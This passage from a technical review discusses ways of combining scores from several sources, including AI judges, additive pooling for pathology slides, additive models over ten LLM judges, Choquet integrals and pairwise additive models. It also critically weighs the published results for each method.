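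Advice differs on whether to weight the judges. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) recommends majority vote, citing studies of 10 to 20 fairly good human annotators in which majority vote beat Dawid-Skene and GLAD. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends the reliability models when judges agree poorly or seem to have different biases. These recommendations are compatible because weights can't add much when all the judges are about equally good.

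The calibration results suggest more caution about reliability models for AI judges than for people. Singer and colleagues compared human labellers and language models on the same task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With humans, the calibration gap was 6.8 points for Dawid-Skene and 16.9 for majority vote. With language models, Dawid-Skene had the larger gap, at 8.9 points compared with 1.5 for majority vote. Their summary table gives larger gaps for a crowd of language models, 17.1 for Dawid-Skene and 9.2 for majority vote. Shared errors would produce this pattern, because Dawid-Skene treats agreement as independent confirmation.

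Another approach is to choose sources that are unlikely to share errors. *SALUS* (2026), a system that looks for mistakes in database benchmarks, uses several categories of check, and checks from different categories have an average correlation of only 0.081. That is encouraging, but a low overall correlation doesn't establish conditional independence.

There is less evidence about learned weights. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) describe two methods in *Contract-Explicit Evaluation*. VoirDire sets one weight per judge based on how scores change after superficial edits to the answers, and AGORA estimates how much to trust each judge. Lu and colleagues also trained their own network to combine several ways of scoring the same systems, with different weights for each document. It produced 47 or 48 false ties, compared with 65 for the best fixed rule, but fell one pair of systems short of a target set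 in advance. They conclude that their results don't show the learned parts were necessary.

Better aggregation could still be worthwhile. In the same paper, a study of 17 AI judges and 49,938 comparisons between answers attributes 65% of contested cases to judge error rather than real ambiguity.

In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) used judges to train another model. Their system writes a scoring guide for each question, and a small judge scores answers against the guide to provide the training reward. The researchers compared one judge with panels of five that combined scores in different ways, and tested the trained models on 12 benchmarks.

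| Source of the training signal | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Single judge | 69.3% |
| Panel, rewarded for votes and agreement | 67.7% |
| Panel, average score | 67.3% |
| Panel, average margin | 66.4% |
| Panel, majority vote | 66.2% |
| Panel, average margin and agreement | 66.2% |

Li and colleagues suggest that the extra judges used the scoring scale differently, which blurred the signal. But they give no error bars, and other design choices changed the score by similar amounts. For example, replacing the single judge with a larger one from the same family lowered the score to 66.5%. The single judge's lead may therefore be partly noise, although all five panels scored lower. Four of the five judges in each panel had fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about panels of strong judges. None of the panels used learned weights.

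One panel version did have an advantage when the judge changed. Li and colleagues gave the scoring guides from each version to OLMo-3-7B, a judge that had not taken part in training. With guides from the panel rewarded for votes and agreement, it averaged 46.2% on the JudgeBench benchmark, compared with 40.2% for guides trained with a single judge. They say that all the panel versions transferred better, but in their own figures guides from the two margin-based panels did worse than the single-judge guides, at 38.0% and 31.1%.

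## Can a network be built so that its rule stays readable?

A designer can restrict the form of a combination rule and let the network learn the rule's numbers in training. The most common restriction is an additive model, whose output is a sum of terms, one for each source. The Bayesian product is an additive model when written in log-odds. In a learned additive model, a term can be a curve or a small network, but it depends on only one source, so the model can't represent the rule for the two tank sensors.

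### Additive pooling for pathology slides

In the attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues, the network adds up the weighted patch vectors and passes the total through an output layer g:

> log-odds = g(a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ)

Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, apply the output layer to each patch first and then add the results:

> log-odds = g(a₁h₁) + g(a₂h₂) + … + g(aₙhₙ)

Multiple instance learning (MIL) means learning from one label for a whole group of items, such as all the patches of a slide. Each term g(aₖhₖ) is the contribution of patch k. The contributions add up exactly to the log-odds because the network applies no nonlinear function after adding them. A positive contribution favours the diagnosis and a negative one counts against it. If there are several possible diagnoses, g produces a number for each, so a pathologist can see a separate heatmap for each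 one.

In the earlier example, source P has attention 0.9 and a value of 0.1, source Q has attention 0.1 and a value of 5, and the output layer subtracts 0.4 and sets any negative result to zero. Ordinary pooling gives 0.19. Under additive pooling, P contributes 0 and Q contributes 0.10, for a total of 0.10. Since the answer changes, additive pooling is a new model that needs its own training and does not explain the old one.

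Javed and colleagues prove that the contributions are proportional to Shapley values. This is true if the attention weights stay fixed when a patch is missing, but the network recalculates the weights. Without P, Q would get all the attention and the output would rise from 0.10 to 4.6, even though the heatmap shows a contribution of 0 for P.

The shared attention weights also reintroduce some interactions. Suppose a high tank reading has a value of 1, a low one has a value of 0, and high readings get nine times the attention of low ones. Two high readings then get a weight of 0.5 each, while a high reading paired with a low one gets 0.9. If the output layer converts each weighted value to 0 up to 0.8 and rises to 1 at 0.9, the network reports a fault exactly when the readings disagree. The contributions still add up to the output, but they are attributed entirely to the high reading, even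 though the output depends on both.

Giving every patch the same weight comes closer to a true additive model, because a patch's contribution then depends on the other patches only through their number. Javed and colleagues tested this version and two others. The table shows the chance that a network scores a slide with the condition higher than a slide without it, first for the ordinary network and then for its additive version.

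| Pooling | Breast cancer in lymph nodes | Type of lung cancer | Type of kidney cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.707 → 0.687 | 0.925 → 0.924 | 0.980 → 0.974 |
| Attention | 0.750 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.941 | 0.978 → 0.983 |
| Transformer | 0.775 → 0.844 | 0.932 → 0.934 | 0.983 → 0.986 |

Javed and colleagues conclude that the additive form does not reduce accuracy and may even prevent overfitting. The large gains are all on the lymph node slides. That test set has only 129 slides and the results have no error bars, so chance may explain part of the gains. With equal weights, the additive version did slightly worse on all three tasks. The transformer mixes information between patches before pooling, so one patch's contribution may reflect evidence from elsewhere on the slide.

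To test the heatmaps, a pathologist outlined the cancer in the lymph node test slides, where it often covers less than 1% of the image. The contribution maps matched these outlines better than the attention maps did, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.42 against 0.36 (1 would be a perfect match). Both kinds of map came from the same additive network, so the comparison doesn't show how well attention from an ordinary network would have done.

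The contributions also helped to find the network's mistakes. The network classified one benign slide as malignant, and the attention map did not show why, but the contributions pointed to germinal centres, which are normal structures in lymph nodes. Javed and colleagues then found the same error in several other slides.

They found no practical case where the additive form was too restrictive, but later work may have found one. Afonso and colleagues compared the two kinds of pooling for detecting lung tumours and for detecting mutations in the TP53 gene from breast cancer slides. They also tried a variant of the additive network that used the attention layer from the ordinary network.

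| Task | Attention pooling | Additive pooling | Additive variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | 0.971 ± 0.015 | 0.955 ± 0.012 | 0.963 ± 0.020 |
| TP53 mutation, 10× magnification | 0.711 ± 0.033 | 0.624 ± 0.046 | 0.547 ± 0.045 |
| TP53 mutation, 20× magnification | 0.704 ± 0.040 | 0.624 ± 0.033 | 0.642 ± 0.029 |

The additive form reduces performance only slightly when a single patch can show the tumour. The larger loss on TP53 would make sense if the signs of a mutation lie in combinations of patches, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The labels were noisy, since Afonso and colleagues assumed that every slide from a patient with the mutation showed it, and they used only a random sample of the patches. On most slides at 10× magnification, their variant found no patches in favour of a mutation. No pathologist checked the heatmaps.

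Readable designs don't always give the best explanations. In *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, Early and colleagues (2022) report that explanations fitted after training were up to 30% more accurate than those from existing interpretable designs, which did not yet include additive pooling.

### An additive model for ten AI judges

If each source already supplies a score, an additive model needs only one curve per source. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, tested this with ten AI judges. Each judge is a language model with written instructions to score one quality of an answer from 0 to 4, such as truthfulness, harmlessness or clarity. The additive model is

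> predicted preference = s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + s₁₀(x₁₀)

where xⱼ is the score from judge j and sⱼ is a smooth curve that training fits to the data. Anyone can plot the ten curves and see what each score does to the prediction. The model can't represent a rule such as "clarity matters only if the answer is true", because that rule needs two scores in one term.

The data were 2,000 prompts and answers. The preferences came from a language model that played a character chosen at random for each answer from a set of 14, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. Sprejer and colleagues trained each method on 80% of the examples and measured how much of the variation in preferences it explained in the remaining 20%.

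| Method | Explained variance (R²) |
|---|---|
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 0.578 |
| Additive model | 0.575 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Average of the ten judges, rescaled | 0.498 |
| Best single judge, rescaled | 0.353 |

The network's lead over the additive model is far too small to matter with about 400 test examples, so interactions between judges seem to add little here. It is less clear whether the additive model needed its curves. Sprejer and colleagues describe their linear regressions as fitted to the average score or to the best judge's score. If so, the additive model may have beaten them mainly because it could weight the ten judges differently, which a linear regression on all ten scores could also do.

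The choice of preferences to predict mattered more than the choice of model. The additive model reached 0.695 and the network 0.690 when predicting the average of all 14 characters. For a single character, the result ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for a student. Choosing the character at random adds variation that no combination of judges can predict. All of these preferences come from language models, and Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge that using one language model to grade others is partly circular.

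They also distorted the judges' scores in five ways that kept their order, such as making judges harsher, more generous or less willing to give extreme scores. The average lost up to 40% of its explained variance, while the learned models stayed fairly stable and the additive model held up best. An additive model can undo such a distortion by learning a different curve for the affected judge. This would explain its stability only if the training data included the distorted scores. If a judge became harsher after training, the old curve would no longer correct its scores properly.

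Errors in the preferences themselves were harder to correct. The explained variance stayed above 0.50 when 30% of the preferences contained random noise. But it fell below 0.40 when half were distorted by a consistent bias or by avoidance of extreme ratings, because the models learned the distortion as if it were what people wanted.

### Which judge matters most

Sprejer and colleagues ranked the judges by an importance score equal to one minus the p-value of each judge's curve. Truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency ranked highest, while honesty, harmlessness and explanatory depth ranked lowest. They call the low rank of harmlessness concerning for safety.

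A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large in the data if the judge had no effect. It depends on both the size of the estimated effect and the precision of the estimate. Suppose moving judge X from its lowest score to its highest raises the prediction by 0.1 points, with a standard error of 0.02. For judge Y, the rise is 2 points, with a standard error of 1. X's importance is above 0.999999 and Y's is 0.954, so X ranks higher although its effect is a twentieth as large. A judge with no effect would get an importance of about 0.5 on average, because its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

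Harmlessness could therefore rank low even if its curve is steep. If nearly all the answers were harmless, the data would contain few low scores for estimating the effect. Plotting the curve with its uncertainty would show this, and the curve's height would give the size of the effect in the prediction's units.

Correlated judges also make the curves harder to interpret. If two judges always gave the same score, someone could add any function to one judge's curve and subtract it from the other's without changing any prediction. One curve might rise steeply while the other falls, even though high scores from both judges go with better answers. Statisticians call this concurvity. Real judges are less alike than that, but in a linear model a correlation of 0.95 between two judges makes the standard error of each effect about 3.2 times as large. Judge X's effect would still be 0.1, but its importance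 would drop to 0.88.

This may be why honesty ranks near the bottom and truthfulness near the top. The two judges score related qualities, so either one may be enough for the model. The ranking stayed stable over 20 runs, but these varied how smooth the curves could be and how many pieces each had, so they don't show that a new sample of answers would give the same ranking.

### Learning which average to use

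A tighter restriction leaves only the type of average to training. Many averages have the form

> combined probability = f⁻¹(w₁f(p₁) + w₂f(p₂) + … + wₙf(pₙ))

where the weights are positive and add to 1, and f⁻¹ reverses f. If f leaves each probability unchanged, this is the average of probabilities. If f converts each one to log-odds, it is the average of log-odds. A network can compute several such averages side by side and learn how large a share each should have in the answer. A reader can see the shares and the weights directly.

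Being able to read the learned shares doesn't guarantee that they mean much. For A, B and C, the two averages are nearly the same, so cases like this provide little evidence about which one fits better. The monster-under-the-bed example provides far more, because the averages differ widely for the third bed. If the training data contain few near-certain sources, the learned shares may be almost arbitrary.

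The result is an average whatever the shares are, so training cannot make agreement compound as it does in the Bayesian product.

Several additive models can be combined into another additive model by averaging their log-odds, and each curve in the new model is the average of the corresponding original curves. If their probabilities are averaged instead, the combined model's log-odds are generally no longer a sum of separate curves.

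### A weight for every group of sources

The Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet, allows sources to interact by giving a weight g to every subset of them. To use it, we sort the scores from highest to lowest, h₁ ≥ h₂ ≥ … ≥ hₙ, and multiply each score by the weight that its source adds to the group so far:

> result = h₁ × g(1) + h₂ × [g(1, 2) − g(1)] + … + hₙ × [g(all) − g(all but n)]

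Suppose A and a copy of A each give a score of 0.8, and C gives 0.333. Each has a weight of 0.5 alone. A and its copy together also have a weight of 0.5, while either of them together with C has a weight of 1. The result is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.333 × 0.5 = 0.567, the same as the average of A and C. A plain average of all three would give 0.644, because it counts A twice.

The weights must satisfy a monotonicity constraint. Adding a source to a group can never lower the group's weight, so raising one source's score can never lower the answer. This rules out formulas like the one Douven found, in which a higher forecast from Claude Haiku makes the claim less likely. The network also can't correctly model the tank sensors, where a higher reading sometimes lowers the probability of a fault. It can't use a source that is reliably wrong unless someone reverses that source's scores first.

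If the full group of sources has a weight of 1, the Choquet integral always gives a result between the lowest and highest scores. Depending on the other weights, the result can equal the minimum, the maximum or the mean. If the full group's weight isn't fixed at 1, the integral can also reproduce the Bayesian product. It does so when the inputs are log-odds from an even prior and each group's weight is the number of sources in it.

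Islam, Anderson and colleagues (2019) built the constraint into a network in *Enabling Explainable Fusion in Deep Learning with Fuzzy Integral Neural Networks*. The network calculates each group's weight as the largest weight among its smaller subgroups plus an amount that can't be negative, so ordinary training can adjust these amounts without breaking the constraint. In a test with three sources and 300 artificial examples, the network recovered the true weights with a typical error of about 0.02 or less, even when the labels were noisy.

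The Shapley value here summarises the weights by averaging what a source adds to the groups' weights, so it describes the whole rule rather than a single answer. In the copying example, it is 0.25 for A, 0.25 for the copy and 0.5 for C. An interaction index ranges from −1 for two fully redundant sources to 1 for two that are useful only together. It is −0.5 for A and its copy. The copy's own weight of 0.5 shows that it is informative by itself, which a zero weight in a logistic regression would hide.

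The number of groups limits this approach. Ten sources have 1,024 subsets and 5,120 monotonicity constraints, and Douven's 15 forecasters would have 32,768 subsets. Training can set a group's weight directly only from cases where that group's members have the highest scores, so many weights may have no data to support them. In earlier work, Islam and colleagues developed a check that counts the groups that appear in the training data and flags answers that rely on the missing ones.

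This check proved useful when Islam and colleagues combined seven image networks that classify aerial photographs. Accuracy rose from 96.50% for the best single network to 97.41% on one dataset, and from 96.11% to 97.34% on another, so errors fell by about 26% and 32%. But the Shapley values were all between 0.141 and 0.148, close to the 1/7 (about 0.143) that equal sources would have, and the interactions were near zero, so the network had learned almost exactly a plain average. They don't report how a plain average performed, so the subset weights may not have improved accuracy.

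Islam and colleagues traced the result to the training data. The seven networks were often all 100% certain of the same label, so their scores were tied and the program usually sorted them in its default order. Seven sources can be sorted in 5,040 orders, but the data showed little of that variety. When they combined only three networks, the Shapley values were 0.28, 0.40 and 0.32. Their measurements revealed a weakness in the data that accuracy alone would not have shown.

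*Neural Representation and Learning of Hierarchical 2-additive Choquet Integrals* (Bresson, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) reduces the number of weights by allowing only pairs to interact. The rule then becomes a weighted sum of the individual scores, the lower score in each pair, and the higher score in each pair. The paper applies this rule to choices based on several criteria, such as the price and safety of a car. Someone might prefer a car that scores 0.4 on both criteria to one that scores 1 on either criterion and 0 on the other. A weighted sum of the two scores alone cannot express this preference, because both weights would have to be below 0.4 and still add to 1. A Choquet integral can express it if each criterion alone has a weight below 0.4.

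Bresson and colleagues also arrange the criteria in a hierarchy. For example, purchase price and maintenance cost form an overall price, which the rule later combines with the scores of other groups. For six criteria, the hierarchy takes 12 numbers instead of 62. However, an expert has to choose the groups, and criteria in different groups can interact only through their group scores.

The hierarchical network misclassified 1.9% of cases in the car ratings data, compared with 11.0% for logistic regression and 0.4% for an ordinary network. A version without a hierarchy had an error rate of 16.6% on mammography data, compared with 17.9% for the ordinary network, but that difference is smaller than the variation between random splits of the data. Hierarchies supplied by experts helped, but those that Bresson and colleagues guessed sometimes made the results worse.

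The weights also varied much less between training runs than hidden-unit weights usually do. Over 100 runs on one dataset, no weight had a standard deviation above 0.011. A reader can therefore compare the weights with an expert's expectations without worrying that another run would change them much.

### Additive models with pairwise terms

An additive model can also include pairs directly, with a curve for each source and a surface for each chosen pair:

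> log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

A pairwise term can correct double counting. In the earlier record, where B gets its information from A, the weights are 1.386 for A and 1.099 for B. If a missing report adds nothing, a pairwise term of −1.099 when both sources report brings the total back to A's weight alone. B's reliability and its dependence on A are then represented by separate numbers, as in an explicit rule. Training can separate them only if some past cases have B's report but not A's.

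Pairwise terms can represent the tank sensors too, but they can't represent a pattern that appears only when three sources are considered together. Fifteen sources form 105 pairs, and the surfaces that existing methods learn can be very irregular. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that people can't check such surfaces against what they know about the subject, even though anyone can plot them.

Koike's model replaces them with a small number of smooth hills and valleys. Each one depends on two inputs selected during training, and eight numbers describe its height, position, direction and widths. In an example about survival on the *Titanic*, the model has three such terms. For one passenger, they contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. Adding the constant of −0.010 gives log-odds of about −1.92, which is a survival probability of 13%. The −2.012 term covers adults in the lower class.

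The main tests used 15 terms. In the table, the results for bicycle rentals and house prices are errors, so lower is better. The income result is how often a model ranks a person with a high income above one with a low income, and higher is better.

| Model | Bicycle rentals | House prices | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 141.9 | 0.728 | 0.907 |
| Free curves, no pairs | 99.8 | 0.550 | 0.928 |
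| Koike's model | 66.0 | 0.589 | 0.912 |
| Free curves and pairs | 49.4 | 0.462 | 0.929 |

Pairs of inputs matter a great deal for bicycle rentals, perhaps because the busiest hours differ between working days and weekends. For rentals, Koike's simple shapes capture about two thirds of the improvement that free-form pairs make over separate curves. On house prices and income, Koike's shapes do worse than separate curves alone.

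The terms can also overlap. Two of the three in the *Titanic* example concern women, so a reader has to add both to see how being a woman affects the prediction. The result also depended on the starting point, so Koike trained each model from ten random starts and kept the best fit to the training data. Other starts may select different pairs. Koike leaves concurvity, and whether the data determine a single set of terms, to future work.

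### The case for readable models and the problem of opaque inputs

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a general case for such designs in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that an explanation fitted to an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate, especially when the inputs are structured and have a clear meaning. The philosopher Alex John London argued in the same year that accuracy can matter more than explanation in medicine, where doctors already rely on treatments that work for unknown reasons.

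The results for AI judges support Rudin on accuracy, since the additive model did about as well as the network. The results for TP53 mutations and car ratings show that a restriction can reduce accuracy, although the restricted model for car ratings was still fairly accurate. A designer can measure the loss by training an unrestricted network on the same data and comparing the two. If the difference is negligible, there is little reason to accept an unreadable rule.

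A harder objection is that the inputs to a readable rule may be opaque. In additive pooling, a person can see that a patch contributed 1.2 to the log-odds, but not how a large network computed that number from the pixels. Sun and colleagues similarly complain that heatmaps give pathologists limited insight. A heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not what the network found there.

Concept MIL bases its predictions on named concepts. A separate model that links images to text measures how closely each image patch matches a phrase describing a feature of tumour tissue. Concept MIL then predicts from a weighted sum of these concept scores over the most important patches. Its accuracy was above 0.9 on two datasets, comparable to the best existing models.

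The concept names were not always right. In early tests, patches of fat cells got high scores for "fibrous tissue", so Sun and colleagues had a pathologist look at five high-scoring patches for each concept and removed the concepts that didn't match. This check can catch a concept that gives high scores to the wrong tissue, but not one that gives low scores to much of the right tissue. An ordinary attention network also selects which patches the readable sum includes. A second attention step adjusts each concept's weight for each slide, so the same concept score can count more on one slide than on another.

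Other designs define the inputs differently. *SI-MIL* (2023) applies a linear rule to measured properties of the tissue, such as the shapes of cell nuclei. These properties have a definite physical meaning, but Sun and colleagues point out that there are 205 of them and that they are affected by mistakes in the program that outlines the nuclei. *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find the concepts, so nobody has to list them in advance, but people then have to work out what each concept represents, which named inputs were supposed to make unnecessary.

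Rules between concepts can catch some errors. *Factor Graph-Based Interpretable Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a disturbed image that a network still labels "dog" but explains by "wings" and "plume". The paper's system uses a factor graph to record which concepts and answers belong together or exclude each other, and it changes the concepts when they break too many of these rules. But it assumes the disturbance has left the answer correct. If the answer is wrong, the correction may produce a plausible explanation for it.

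A readable rule can be useful even when its inputs are opaque. Javed and colleagues could trace a false diagnosis to germinal centres without understanding how the network recognised them, because the contribution came from a region that a pathologist could examine. The benefit is smaller when each input mixes several kinds of evidence. Each of Sprejer and colleagues' judges reads the whole answer, so a judge for clarity may also give lower scores to false statements. The additive model would then attribute evidence about truth to clarity. Researchers could check this by changing a fact in an answer while keeping the wording equally clear, and seeing whether the clarity score changes.
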